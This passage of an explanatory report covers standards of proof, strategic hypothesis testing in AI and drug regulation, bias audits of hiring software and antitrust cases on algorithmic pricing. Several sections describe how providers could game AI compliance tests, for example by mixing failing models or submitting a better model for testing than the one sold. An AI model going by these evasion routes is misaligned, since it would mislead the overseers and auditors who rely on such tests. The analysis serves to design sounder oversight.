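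A stricter standard of proof can lead to more mistaken findings. *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) compares monitoring, where officials look out for suspicious acts, with investigation, where they wait until some harm comes to light and then try to find out who did it. Under investigation, a stricter standard weakens deterrence, so more harm occurs and sets off more investigations, any of which may end with a finding against the wrong party. An overseer who waits for bank details to appear online and then looks for the agent that leaked them is relying on investigation.

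These effects complicate any rule that names a required probability of guilt. A higher threshold demands stronger evidence, which makes guilt more likely in the cases that just pass it. But it also encourages more benign acts, which makes guilt less likely. The probability can therefore fall as the threshold rises, and then rise again. Kaplow shows that several thresholds, or none, may satisfy "more likely than not".

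The overseer can sometimes escape the trade-off by changing the penalty too. If it adopts the strict standard and raises the fine to $150,000, the expected fine is $12,000 for a careless company and $1,200 for a careful one. Careless companies that would gain $10,000 stay away, and all 1,000 careful ones launch. Kaplow finds that, quite generally, raising the penalty and the threshold together, so that deterrence stays the same, reduces chilling. Examining 30% of agents instead of 20% would have the same effect without a larger fine, but it would take more staff. Raising the fine works only up to the amount a company can pay, so a start-up with $50,000 in the bank has no more to fear from a fine of $150,000 than from one of $100,000.

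### Permits and orders about the future

Kaplow treats decisions about future conduct separately. When an agency licenses a drug or permits a merger, most of what is at stake is the effect of the drug or merger itself. A doctor deciding whether to operate is in a similar position. The test score at which surgeons operate doesn't affect who gets the disease, so the doctor can simply weigh the two possible mistakes, as in the last section. Kaplow observes that such agencies don't usually apply the preponderance rule. A drug regulator may approve a drug that helps fewer than half of the patients who take it, if it helps those patients dramatically and the side effects are mild.

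The same reasoning applies to an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. An overseer deciding whether to suspend a shopping agent should consider how much damage it is likely to do next, whether or not the company was at fault. If the overseer wants to fine the company for launching the agent, the standard of proof should depend on how the fine will influence other companies. The same evidence may be enough for the suspension but too weak for the fine, or the reverse.

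In practice the two overlap. A company loses money when an overseer suspends its product, so the prospect of suspension deters and chills much as a fine does. A permit rule also influences which companies apply, which the comparison with the doctor leaves out.

### What providers choose to disclose

The rule also affects how much evidence the overseer sees, because the choice of null hypothesis can reward either secrecy or disclosure, as Cen and Alur point out.

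The effect can be large. Suppose a city bans hiring software that passes men more often than women by more than five percentage points, and its auditor tests at the 5% significance level. One company's tool passes 50% of men and 40% of women, so it breaks the rule. Another company's tool passes 50% of each.

| | Data on 100 men and 100 women | Data on 2,000 men and 2,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor presumes compliance: chance of condemning the biased tool | 18% | 94% |
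| Auditor presumes non-compliance: chance of clearing the fair tool | 17% | 94% |

When the auditor presumes compliance, the company with the biased tool has a strong incentive to hand over the small file. The company with the fair tool has almost no reason to hand over the large one, because it passes about 99% of the time with the small file. The auditor therefore can't infer much from a small file, which either company might have sent. When the auditor presumes non-compliance, the company with the fair tool needs the large file to have a good chance of passing, and the company with the biased tool will probably fail whichever file it sends.

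New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in 2023 and covers hiring software, leaves employers a lot of room for such choices, and it also doesn't specify a null hypothesis. Employers may not use automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year and the results are public. The auditor must use historical data to compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. Employers may leave out certain periods if they disclose it. They may not infer an applicant's sex or ethnicity, so the comparison excludes people who didn't state them, and an employer that never asked may have little usable data. If the auditor presumes compliance, each of these gaps makes it easier for a biased tool to pass.

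The rules let auditors use test data, such as made-up applications, if there is too little historical data for a statistically significant result. This makes sense only if the auditor presumes noncompliance. If the auditor presumes compliance, a fair tool will usually produce no significant result however much data the employer supplies, so a fair employer's records would nearly always look inadequate.

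Cen and Alur don't recommend one presumption for every purpose, and the table shows why that would be hard. An employer with a fair tool and only 200 applicants would fail 83% of the time under a presumption of non-compliance, even if it disclosed all its data. The reward for disclosure is useful only if the provider can't choose which data to disclose. A tool exactly at the legal limit has a 5% chance of passing on one month's data, but a 46% chance of passing in at least one of twelve months.

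An auditor who can run the tool depends less on the provider. Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, meaning that they can submit inputs of their choice and see the outputs but not the system's inner workings. An auditor could then submit 4,000 applications regardless of what records the employer had kept, though the results would be informative only if the applications resembled real ones.

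### When a failing product is worth submitting

A presumption of non-compliance doesn't stop a provider from submitting a product it knows to be bad in the hope of passing by luck. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) works out when this is profitable. In economics, a principal sets the terms of a deal and an agent, here the provider, responds to them, often knowing something the principal does not. In the paper's example, a drug company can pay $10 million for a clinical trial. The regulator's test approves 80% of effective drugs and 5% of ineffective ones, and the company knows whether its drug is effective.

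A company with an ineffective drug applies if

*false-positive rate × profit if approved > cost of applying*

Suppose a company knows its drug doesn't work, but the drug has a 5% chance of being approved anyway, and applying costs $10 million. If approval is worth $100 million, applying would lose the company $5 million on average, so it doesn't apply, and every drug on the market is effective. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company expects to gain $40 million by applying under the same test. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would then be ineffective.

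A bluffing company has nothing to gain from applying if the false-positive rate is no higher than the cost divided by the profit, which is 1% for the billion-dollar drug. If the same companies kept applying, cutting the rate from 5% to 1% would remove four-fifths of the bad approvals. It can remove nearly all of them because bluffing companies no longer have a reason to apply. Bates and colleagues use a rate of 0.5%, at which a bluffing company would lose $5 million on average.

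They also consider rules that are more flexible than pass or fail, such as a licence to earn up to an amount that depends on the strength of the evidence. The right measure of evidence here is an e-value, which Ramdas and Wang (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing with E-values*, define as a statistic that is never negative and whose expected value is at most one if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose the null hypothesis is that a drug doesn't work, the trial costs $10 million, and the licence lets the company earn up to that cost times the e-value. An e-value of 30 would allow it to earn up to $300 million. But if the drug doesn't work, the e-value averages at most one, so the company can expect a licence worth no more than the $10 million it spent.

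Bates and colleagues prove that a regulator has to use licences of this kind if it doesn't know how common bad products are and wants the best worst-case guarantee. In the worst case, almost every potential applicant has a bad product, so any scheme that lets those applicants profit will attract many of them and do more harm than good. Among the permitted licences, a company with a drug that works would choose an all-or-nothing one, with a false-positive rate equal to the cost of the trial divided by the profit. For a drug worth $50 million, that rate is 20%. The conventional 5% is therefore too lenient for very profitable drugs and stricter than necessary for less profitable ones.

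Bates and colleagues compare three simplified versions of how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs. They assume that the final trials cost $50 million and calculate what a company could expect to gain by submitting a placebo.

| Route to approval | Chance that a placebo passes | Expected gain if approval is worth $1 billion | If worth $10 billion | If worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
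| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial with a stricter cut-off | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| One success in two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The usual requirement of two successful trials makes bluffing unprofitable except for the biggest sellers. Under the loosest approval route, bluffing roughly breaks even for a billion-dollar drug and is very profitable above that. The FDA is normally stricter than this, but it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one. None of this is evidence that companies submit placebos. The FDA uses a great deal of discretion, estimates of trial costs vary widely, and the calculation leaves out what a company would lose if people discovered the bluff.

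The threshold formula in the last section needs care because changing the threshold can change which cases come up for judgment. In 2019, Isakov and colleagues weighed the harm of approving an ineffective drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one, and recommended false-positive rates from 1% to 30% depending on the disease. Bates and colleagues object that this analysis ignores how looser standards would change which drugs companies submit. A 30% rate might be right for the drugs now in trials but still lead companies to submit many worse ones.

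A strict standard can also deter companies from submitting good products. With an 80% chance of approval, an effective drug is worth a $10 million trial only if approval would earn its maker more than $12.5 million. If a stricter test cut that chance to 40%, the drug would have to earn more than $25 million. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) counts effective products that nobody submits as false negatives and lets companies choose the size of the trial. It finds that the common 5% threshold suits the median revenues in three major categories of drugs. This is compatible with Bates and colleagues' warning, which mostly concerns drugs that earn far more than the median.

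Software developers rarely produce all their evidence in one large trial, and can instead test continuously and stop when the results look good. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, design contracts under which a provider with a failing product can't expect to profit, no matter when it stops testing. One version lets the provider earn more as its evidence reaches set milestones. The chance that a failing product's evidence ever reaches a level of 20 is at most 1 in 20, and for a level of 100 it is at most 1 in 100. With an entry cost of $10 million, the regulator could let the provider earn $100 million on reaching 20 and another $500 million on reaching 100. Each milestone is worth at most $5 million on average to a provider with a failing product, so the two together are worth no more than the entry cost. An overseer could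 use the same arithmetic to widen an AI product's release in stages as the evidence builds.

### Which requirements can sort providers perfectly

So far the overseer has had a single standard that a product either meets or doesn't. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask which standards would keep out every non-compliant provider and retain every compliant one. The provider pays a fee to enter the market and gets a licence whose value depends on test results. The overseer can't see inside the model and sees only a sample from the evidence distribution, the paper's term for the pattern of results the model would produce in unlimited testing.

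They prove that perfect sorting is possible if and only if the evidence distributions that break the rule form a closed, convex set. "Convex" means that any random mixture of two failing distributions also fails. "Closed" means, roughly, that the set includes its boundary, so a model exactly on the boundary counts as failing.

Suppose a model for reading X-rays has to be more than 70% accurate for men and more than 70% accurate for women. One model is 95% accurate for men and 55% for women, and another is 55% accurate for men and 95% for women, so both fail. But a provider that sends each X-ray to one of the two models at random will be 75% accurate for both groups, and will pass without improving either model.

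Whether this counts as cheating is debatable, since men and women really do get 75% accuracy, but its effect on licensing is a more serious problem. The average value of a licence for the mixture is the average of its values for the two failing models, so if a provider can't expect to recover the entry fee with either model, it can't with the mixture either. An honest provider with a single model that is 75% accurate for both groups has the same evidence distribution as the mixture. It therefore can't expect to recover the fee and stays out of the market, even though it complies. The overseer can make entry worthwhile for this provider only by also making it worthwhile to enter with at least one of the failing models.

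If the failing set is closed and convex, then for any compliant provider there is a way of scoring the test results that gives it a higher average than every failing provider. The overseer can then set the fee and the licence so that only the compliant provider gains by entering. A rule about a single average has a failing set of this kind. If two models are both less than 80% accurate overall, no mixture of them can be more than 80% accurate.

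Checklists usually don't meet the convexity condition. A provider fails a checklist if it fails any item, so the checklist's failing set is the union of the items' failing sets. That union usually isn't convex, even when each item's set is. The X-ray rule has only two items and still breaks the condition. Singh and colleagues note that rules about the worst-served group, or about fairness between subgroups, often break it too.

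The overseer can avoid this problem by also excluding everything that a provider could produce by mixing failing models. This keeps bad providers out, but it can also turn away good ones. A model that is 100% accurate for men and 70% accurate for women fails the X-ray rule, as does a model with those figures reversed. An equal mixture of the two is 85% accurate for both groups, so the overseer would have to exclude models that are 80% accurate for everyone, even though they beat both requirements by ten points. Alternatively, the overseer could replace the checklist with a weighted average. A rule that average accuracy must exceed 70% is easy to enforce, but it gives up some of the protection that the original rule was meant to provide, because it would admit the model that is 55% accurate for women.

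Singh and colleagues tested this in simulations. In one, the overseer banned three patterns of results and checked each provider against them separately. A provider that mixed all three got a licence because the mixture didn't resemble any one of them. When the overseer also banned every mixture of the three, the provider had no reason to enter. In another simulation, models had to tell land birds from water birds in photographs where the background usually indicated the answer. The entry fee was 15 and the largest possible licence was worth 250. The licence of a model trained to do well on the unusual photographs grew to the maximum, while a model that relied on the background never recovered its fee.

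The theorem applies to many proposals for making AI providers prove compliance, including those that ask for a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). When the condition fails, such proposals may still be workable, but they can't sort providers perfectly.

### Providers who don't know, and samples that aren't honest

These results assume that providers know their own product and act rationally. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that real providers may be cautious, confused or colluding, and that the guarantees hold only on average, before the test is run, so a provider that applies against its own interest can still pass by chance.

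Ignorance may matter more than irrationality, because AI developers often don't know whether their product would meet a standard. In the billion-dollar example with a 1% false-positive rate, suppose a provider thinks its product has a 5% chance of working. If an effective product still has an 80% chance of approval, the provider can expect to gain about $39.5 million by applying. If many providers like this applied and had judged their chances correctly, about 19% of the approved products would be ineffective. The stricter rate deters providers who know their product doesn't work, but those who think it might work still apply, so the overseer still has to weigh the harm of approving bad products against the harm of rejecting good ones.

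The overseer also needs to know roughly how much a provider would profit from approval. If it underestimates that profit by a factor of ten, it will set the false-positive rate ten times too high. It could raise the entry fee to be safe, but Singh and colleagues warn that shifting the burden to providers may already favour large, established companies. They also note that a scheme can sort providers perfectly by the wrong measure, which would make a weak standard look rigorous.

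Finally, the tested sample must come from the product customers will use. Hossain and colleagues assume that legal and reputational risks stop companies from falsifying their results. Without those risks, a provider could submit a careful version of its model for testing and then sell a cheaper one that fails. Its chance of approval would be 80% instead of 1%, and in the billion-dollar example it could expect to gain $790 million. Lowering the false-positive rate would barely affect this provider, because the version it submits is good enough to pass. To deter it, the overseer would have to recheck the product after release and penalise any switch, and the standard of proof for that penalty would again depend on deterrence and chilling.

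## How antitrust courts tell conspiracy from parallel conduct

Courts in price-fixing cases have long had to judge conduct that looks the same whether or not anyone did wrong. A customer who suspects the two hardware shops of fixing prices can sue them under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, but has to prove that they made an agreement. The judge requires less evidence at the start of the case than later, because the customer begins with little more than public prices and sees the shops' records only partway through.

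### From complaint to trial

The shops will usually begin by asking the judge to dismiss the complaint. The judge takes the customer's factual claims as true and asks whether they make an agreement plausible. The Supreme Court set this standard in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), in which telephone customers accused the regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. Each company had stayed out, but each had its own reasons to, and the Court rejected the complaint. The customers needed enough facts to support "a reasonable expectation that discovery will reveal evidence" of an agreement, though they didn't have to show that one was probable.

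Discovery comes next, and it can cost defendants millions of dollars. In *Twombly*, the Court worried that they would settle weak claims just to avoid the expense.

After discovery, the defendants usually ask for summary judgment, a ruling that no reasonable jury could find against them. The exclusion standard belongs to this stage. Its wording comes from *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), about a herbicide maker that dropped a discount dealer after other dealers complained. The Supreme Court held that the complaints alone would not let a jury find an agreement. The dealer needed evidence "that tends to exclude the possibility" of independent action, a phrase that Chen (2026), in *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox*, quotes as the test American courts still use. (The dealer had such evidence and kept its jury verdict.)

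*Matsushita v. Zenith* (1986) applied *Monsanto*'s wording to summary judgment; *Monsanto* itself had already gone to trial. American television makers accused Japanese rivals of conspiring for two decades to drive them out of business by selling at a loss. Most of the justices thought this plan made so little economic sense that the plaintiffs needed unusually persuasive evidence. Conduct "as consistent with permissible competition as with illegal conspiracy" was not enough.

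Evidence that fits both explanations equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds. To meet the "tends to exclude" standard, the plaintiff therefore needs some evidence that is clearly more likely if the firms agreed, but doesn't have to eliminate every innocent explanation. At trial, the jury in a civil case decides whether an agreement is more likely than not, and a plaintiff who wins collects three times the loss.

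Strictly, a complaint does not have to meet the exclusion standard. But this rule has become less clear because the Court in *Twombly* borrowed from *Monsanto* and *Matsushita* to explain why parallel conduct is ambiguous, and the regional federal appeals courts, or circuits, have drawn different lessons. The Second Circuit held in *Anderson News* (2012) that a complaint need not rule out independent action. A year later, in the securities case *Century Aluminum*, the Ninth Circuit required plaintiffs facing a convincing innocent explanation to plead facts "tending to exclude" it. California has since told its own courts not to require this in antitrust complaints. The difference matters a great deal because the evidence that would exclude an innocent explanation is usually in the defendants' files.

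### The text-messaging case

In the late 2000s, customers sued AT&T, Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile, which together carried about 90% of American text messages. They alleged that the four carriers had exchanged price information at trade-association meetings, replaced their varied, complicated price plans with a uniform one, and raised prices by a third at about the same time, even though their costs were falling steeply. In 2010, the Seventh Circuit let the case go ahead. Judge Richard Posner found the alleged conspiracy plausible even though the customers had no direct evidence of it.

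Five years later, the same court, with Posner writing again, upheld summary judgment for the carriers. Discovery had turned up embarrassing emails, including one in which a T-Mobile manager called a price increase "colusive [sic] and opportunistic". But the customers couldn't connect him with anyone at a rival carrier. He had also written that T-Mobile did not have to follow the others, which suggests that no agreement required it to. The rest of the evidence was consistent with follow-the-leader pricing. With only four large sellers, each could raise its price in the hope that the others would see the benefit and do the same.

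The customers' account of the prices was much the same in 2015 as in 2010, but by then they had searched the carriers' files. Finding nothing in a thorough search is evidence against an agreement. Suppose there was a 50% chance before the search that the carriers had agreed, and that discovery would find traces of six in ten such agreements. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 29%. An overseer who has seen only the prices can therefore reasonably keep investigating on a level of suspicion that would be too weak to justify a penalty after a full investigation.

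### Which plus factors discriminate

"Plus factors" are additional facts that make an agreement more likely than independent action. Courts have no fixed list of them, but in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a ruling on hotel-pricing software, the Third Circuit named three main kinds: a motive to fix prices, conduct against the firm's own interests, and evidence of a traditional conspiracy, such as meetings or assurances.

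Evidence of motive and of action against self-interest often fails to separate an agreement from tacit collusion. In a market with few sellers, every seller has a motive to keep prices up, and every seller that does so gives up sales it could win by undercutting, whether or not the sellers have agreed. In *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, Sethi calls this difficulty the "paradox of proof", a term from Kaplow. Conditions that help an agreement last, such as few sellers and visible prices, also make tacit collusion easier, and firms that can coordinate by watching one another have less reason to risk talking.

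To illustrate the paradox with invented numbers, suppose that 70% of markets are competitive, 20% have tacit collusion and 10% have an agreement. Each row below adds one piece of evidence to those above it.

| New evidence | How often it appears under competition | Under tacit collusion | Under an agreement | Chance that customers overpay | Chance of an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 30% | 10% |
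| Prices jump while costs stay flat | 5% | 60% | 60% | 84% | 28% |
| Only three firms sell the product | 20% | 80% | 60% | 95% | 26% |
| A private message to a rival about future prices | 2% | 2% | 40% | 99% | 87% |

Learning that there are only three sellers makes it more likely that customers are overpaying, but slightly less likely that the sellers agreed to overcharge them, because three sellers can often keep prices high without an agreement. The private message identifies the agreement. An overseer who only wants to stop the overcharge had nearly all the evidence it needed two rows before the message.

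A message to rivals can be strong evidence of conspiracy even if it contains no promise. In *United States v. Foley* (1979), the host of a private dinner for estate agents in Washington, DC announced a plan to raise commissions from 6% to 7%, adding that the others could do as they liked. Several of them also raised their commissions. In the 1990s, the Justice Department sued airlines that had posted planned fare increases days in advance on a shared computer system, with codes that rivals, but not passengers, could read. An airline would postpone its increase if the others didn't match it. The airlines argued that advance notice helped passengers, but nobody could buy a ticket at the future fare. In each case, the message was useful mainly to competitors, so a firm acting independently would have had little reason to send it.

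Sethi calls arrangements like these "tacit agreements". They can be illegal under US law, even though tacit collusion is lawful. Unlike tacit collusion, a tacit agreement depends on some avoidable step, such as the private announcement, that a court can forbid without interfering with ordinary pricing.

### What the older cases accepted

The Supreme Court once inferred agreements more readily. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a Texas cinema chain wrote to film distributors demanding that they make rival cinemas charge more for tickets. Each letter listed all the recipients, so every distributor knew that its competitors had received the same demand. Complying made little sense for a distributor acting alone, but all would profit if they all complied. The Court found a conspiracy without any evidence that the distributors had spoken to one another. It held that knowing of the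 invitation to act together and going along with it was enough.

In *American Tobacco* (1946), the Court upheld convictions of the three big cigarette companies, which had about 90% of the market. All three had raised their list price to $6.85 per thousand cigarettes on the same day, while their costs were falling. Those prices were almost certainly not competitive, but three firms watching one another could have reached them without an agreement. Sethi quotes a textbook that calls the evidence "barely sufficient" at best.

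By 1954, the Court was stressing that parallel behaviour does not by itself prove an agreement, and *Matsushita* later turned that caution into a formal requirement. Judges now tend to give most weight to evidence that rivals communicated. The tobacco plaintiffs would probably struggle to reach a jury today on the pricing evidence alone. *Interstate Circuit* would fare better because the letter is a communication, even though it came from the cinema chain. The case has also become the natural precedent for competitors' use of shared software. Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025) describes the US antitrust agencies' argument that a software company can issue the invitation and that competitors can accept it by signing up.

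### Why tacit collusion is lawful

Courts have two practical reasons for tolerating tacit collusion. First, prices don't reliably prove it. In *Theatre Enterprises* (1954), several distributors refused to give a suburban cinema the newest films. Each could earn more by licensing them to downtown cinemas, so each would have refused regardless of what the others did. A rule against parallel conduct would have condemned them for making the same sensible decision.

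The second reason is that courts have no workable order to give, as Judge Breyer's question about ignoring competitors' reactions showed. A judge could forbid firms to publish their prices, but customers need to see them. When petrol stations on the island of Martha's Vineyard faced a price-fixing claim, their lawyers asked whether they were supposed to stop posting their prices, and the court accepted the point. A judge could instead set the prices, but judges are badly placed to do that.

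As a scholar in 1969, Posner argued that tacit collusion could count as an agreement, because a firm that raises its price makes a kind of offer, which a rival accepts by raising its own. Donald Turner, the other leading scholar in the debate, accepted that "agreement" could be read that broadly but saw no sensible remedy. Posner's emphasis had changed by the 2015 text-messaging opinion, in which he wrote that tacit collusion does not violate the Sherman Act "and probably shouldn't".

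Some courts also reason from the statute that responding to a rival's price isn't an agreement. This reason would still apply even if proof and remedies became easy.

### Shared pricing software in court

Two lawsuits over software from Cendyn have had opposite results so far. Cendyn's GuestRev program recommends room rates to hotels, and the company has advertised that hotels accept the recommendations 90% of the time. In the first suit, guests accused hotels on the Las Vegas Strip of using GuestRev to inflate prices. The hotels had started using it at different times between 2004 and 2014. Each gave it private data on its own rooms, but the guests did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's data to advise another.

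The guests also dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves to follow the recommendations. Their remaining claim was that the separate software licences, taken together, had raised prices. Writing for the Ninth Circuit in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, Judge Bea (2025) rejected this claim because neither the licences nor the way they operated limited any hotel's ability to compete. In April 2026, the Supreme Court declined to review the decision, which ended the case.

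In *Gibson*, Bea expressly did not decide whether the guests had alleged enough to infer an agreement among the hotels, because the guests had abandoned the point. Sethi therefore reads too much into the case by treating it as a ruling that competitors who subscribe to the same service are engaged in mere parallel conduct.

In July 2026, the Third Circuit let a claim of algorithmic price-fixing by guests of Atlantic City's casino-hotels past a motion to dismiss. According to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), it was the first federal appeals court to do so. The guests alleged that Cendyn's pricing software processed each hotel's private prices and occupancy figures along with its competitors', and that the hotels knew this. They also alleged that Cendyn scored hotels on how often they overrode its prices, and that one of its executives had urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom".

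The hotels' behaviour was the other main plus factor. Between 2017 and 2019, their occupancy allegedly fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. A casino-hotel has an unusually strong reason to fill its rooms, because guests gamble. In 2019, gambling brought in about 55% of the industry's revenue in Atlantic City, and rooms about 19%. The Third Circuit thought that a hotel with falling occupancy would have cut its prices unless it knew that the others would not. It wrote that it could "think of no other explanation" than collusion.

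That is too strong if collusion means an agreement. Each hotel may have kept its prices up because it expected the others to match any cut, which is ordinary tacit collusion. The pattern also doesn't hold for the Hard Rock, which opened in 2018. Its prices showed no clear trend, and its occupancy mostly rose. Neither problem has to defeat a complaint, but both could be serious at summary judgment, where the court noted that the guests would face a higher burden. The court sent the case back to the trial court.

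The two appeals courts disagree less than the results suggest. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit permits algorithmic pricing case against Atlantic City hotels to proceed* identifies the alleged pooling of confidential data as the important difference, and the courts also ruled on different claims. Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, nonetheless see a potential conflict that the Supreme Court might take up. Cendyn's code could show whether the company really pools the data. The trial judge had dismissed the case partly because the guests did not explain how the software used the data. The Third Circuit replied that this amounted to asking them to explain a secret program before they had any right to see it.

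The guests in both cases had to infer what the software did. In the suits against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, the plaintiffs had much more evidence. RealPage allegedly gave each landlord a list of the rivals whose data informed its recommendations, and its advisers pressed landlords to accept the recommended rents. One RealPage executive, asked about the software's part in rising rents, said, "I think it's driving it, quite honestly." In December 2023, a federal judge in Tennessee let the tenants' main claims proceed, partly because landlords had allegedly switched from filling flats to charging more and leaving some empty. The judge declined to treat the arrangement as illegal per se, meaning illegal without any inquiry into its effects, because landlords remained free to reject the recommended rents.

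The Justice Department and several states also sued RealPage, and the department announced a settlement in November 2025. RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' private data when it recommends rents, and to use private data to train its models only when that data is at least a year old. It admitted no wrongdoing. A month earlier, Greystar and 25 other property companies had agreed to pay more than $141 million to settle the tenants' claims. The settlements do not establish that the landlords conspired, since defendants facing triple damages may settle claims they would probably defeat.

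Yardi, another supplier of rent-setting software, lost at an early stage of one case and won at a later stage of another. In December 2024, a federal judge in Seattle refused to dismiss a suit against it, using reasoning much like that in *Interstate Circuit*. The suit alleged that Yardi had invited landlords to share sensitive data in return for higher rents, and that they had accepted by signing up. The judge went further than the one in Tennessee and held that such an arrangement would be illegal per se. But in October 2025, a California state court gave Yardi summary judgment in a similar case, after discovery, which included the software's code, turned up no evidence that it used one landlord's confidential data to set another's rents.

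### Sethi's argument that code changes the rule

Sethi argues that both practical reasons for tolerating tacit collusion no longer apply when a program sets the price. A court can read the program or run it on test data, whereas it can't directly examine a manager's thoughts. The court can also order a company to change or delete the program without setting prices itself. Choosing to use a collusive algorithm would then be the avoidable step that turns lawful tacit collusion into an unlawful tacit agreement. Sethi proposes a different test for each of three kinds of software.

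For a program with fixed rules, an expert would read the code and look for rules that reward rivals for raising prices or punish them for cutting prices. Sethi's main example is Project Nessie, an Amazon program that, according to the Federal Trade Commission, predicted which online shops would follow a price increase. Amazon allegedly raised prices where it expected other shops to follow, reversed the increases if they didn't, and made more than $1 billion in extra profit. It also allegedly switched Nessie on and off at least eight times, which suggests that Amazon could do business without the program.

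A program that learns its own strategy may have no readable rule, so the expert would run a copy in a simulated market, force a rival to cut its price and watch how the program responds. In an experiment by Calvano and colleagues, a learning program responded to such a cut by charging low prices for a long time, then gradually returning to high ones. If a program fails this test, Sethi suggests retraining it without access to rivals' past prices, or with a penalty for strategies that look collusive.

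For software that many competitors share, Sethi adopts a test devised by the economist Joseph Harrington. The prices clients charge should rise as more competitors use the program if it coordinates them, but should not depend on the number of users if it advises each client independently. The remedy for coordination would be to bar those firms from using that supplier.

A plaintiff whose test succeeded would not need a full inquiry into the market. The company would then have to justify the software, and the plaintiff could answer that a less harmful design would bring the same benefits.

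In *A General Framework for Analyzing the Effects of Algorithms*, Gal and Padilla (2024) give a broader reason for revisiting the rules. Many of competition law's presumptions are about how people behave in markets, and some no longer hold when programs make the decisions. Tacit collusion used to be fragile because sellers were slow to notice a rival's price cut and often misread it. A petrol station owner once had to drive around town to check rivals' prices and climb a ladder to change his own. Software can check and change prices in milliseconds. Gal and Padilla conclude that the old presumptions now produce false negatives that are more frequent and more harmful. They also expect more false positives, though in fewer cases, and think some rules should become more lenient.

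The threshold formula shows roughly how large the effect is. Suppose that one market in ten used to have harmful coordination, and that intervening wrongly did as much harm as failing to intervene when needed. An overseer then needed evidence nine times as likely under coordination as under competition. If software doubles both the share of harmful markets and the harm in each, evidence only twice as likely is enough. An overseer who still required a ratio of nine would fail to intervene in many cases where doing so would do more good than harm. How much software has changed either the share or the harm is an empirical question, and Gal and Padilla describe the economic research on it as still in its infancy.

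### Does the rule have no error costs?

Sethi writes that targeting such software "generates no error costs", but elsewhere that the risk of discouraging useful conduct is "relatively low". Only the second claim is defensible.

Reading a program's code reveals its pricing rule but not always the rule's effect, which can depend on whether the rival uses the same rule. Sethi gives "charge 99.8% of the rival's price" as an unambiguous example of a collusive rule. But if both hardware shops used it, they would keep undercutting each other, and the price of the drill would fall from $120 to below $100 in 92 moves. If only one shop used it, the other would learn that price cuts win it almost no customers, and might well keep its price high.

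Responding to a rival's price is also a normal part of competition. If one shop raises its price, some of its customers will go to a second shop, which may then earn more by raising its own price slightly, even if it ignores how the first will react. The expert therefore has to distinguish a reward or punishment from an ordinary response, which takes judgment about the market as well as the code. Chen adds that even simple rules can become enormously complex when a company combines enough of them. With learning programs, the expert's conclusion also depends on how closely the simulation resembles the real market.

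The test for shared software can indicate coordination where there is none. Suppose each of two hardware shops earns the most by charging $60 plus half of the other's price, so both charge $120. A new program spots customers who are willing to pay more, so a shop that uses it earns the most by charging $66 plus half of the other's price. If one shop adopts the program, it will charge $128 and the other $124. If both adopt it, both will charge $132. The average price among users rises from $128 to $132 as adoption spreads, although neither shop is trying to influence the other. Sethi says that this pattern should appear "if and only if" the software is helping firms to coordinate.

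Sethi cites real evidence that is harder to explain away, a study of German petrol stations in places with only two competitors. Margins did not change when one station adopted pricing software, but they rose by 29% when both did. If the software had just been better at spotting willing customers, a single adopter should have gained too. The test is useful evidence, but it isn't sufficient proof on its own.

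The remedies can also do harm, because a feature that helps a program collude may also make it more efficient. A program's record of rivals' past prices could help it punish them, but it could also help it predict a seasonal sale and stock up. Harrington, however, wrote that the features of an algorithm that promote collusion "seem quite distinct" from those that make it efficient, and in Sethi's version they are "entirely separate". The RealPage settlement does support Sethi's view that a remedy need not involve setting prices, at least when the problem is private data. Its terms would do little about a program that coordinates using prices anyone can see.

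As with the hardware shops, the rarity of collusion affects how far a positive test result can be trusted. If only 60 of 1,000 pricing programs are collusive, a test that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others would flag 48 correctly and 47 by mistake.

The tests also come too late to help with a complaint. To run them, a plaintiff needs the code, the clients' prices and the dates they signed up, and Sethi expects most of this to come from discovery. But a plaintiff gets discovery only after persuading a judge that an agreement is plausible. Making algorithms easier to inspect therefore does little for plaintiffs like the guests in *Gibson*, who lost before they could inspect anything, unless courts require less of a complaint or an overseer has its own power to demand the code.

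The tests' mistakes matter more when failing a test has worse consequences. If a court only orders a company to retrain its program, a wrongful order may take a few weeks of engineering and make the company's pricing somewhat worse, and the court can reverse the order. The tests may well be accurate enough to justify such orders. But a finding of agreement under Section 1 also exposes the company to triple damages, and fear of those damages could lead many firms to give up harmless pricing software.

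## Laws that lighten or reverse the burden

A plaintiff who can't see inside a company's software will often lose before getting the chance to look. Legislatures and courts can help by requiring less in the complaint, making the defendant hand over records, presuming part of the claim is true once the plaintiff has proved something else, or removing one of the defendant's defenses. Some of these measures help much more than others, and some are much harder on an innocent defendant.

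### California's rule for complaints

AB 325, an amendment to California's main antitrust statute, the Cartwright Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Under its provision on complaints, reprinted in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16756.1*, plaintiffs must still allege facts that make a conspiracy plausible, but they no longer have to allege "facts tending to exclude the possibility of independent action".

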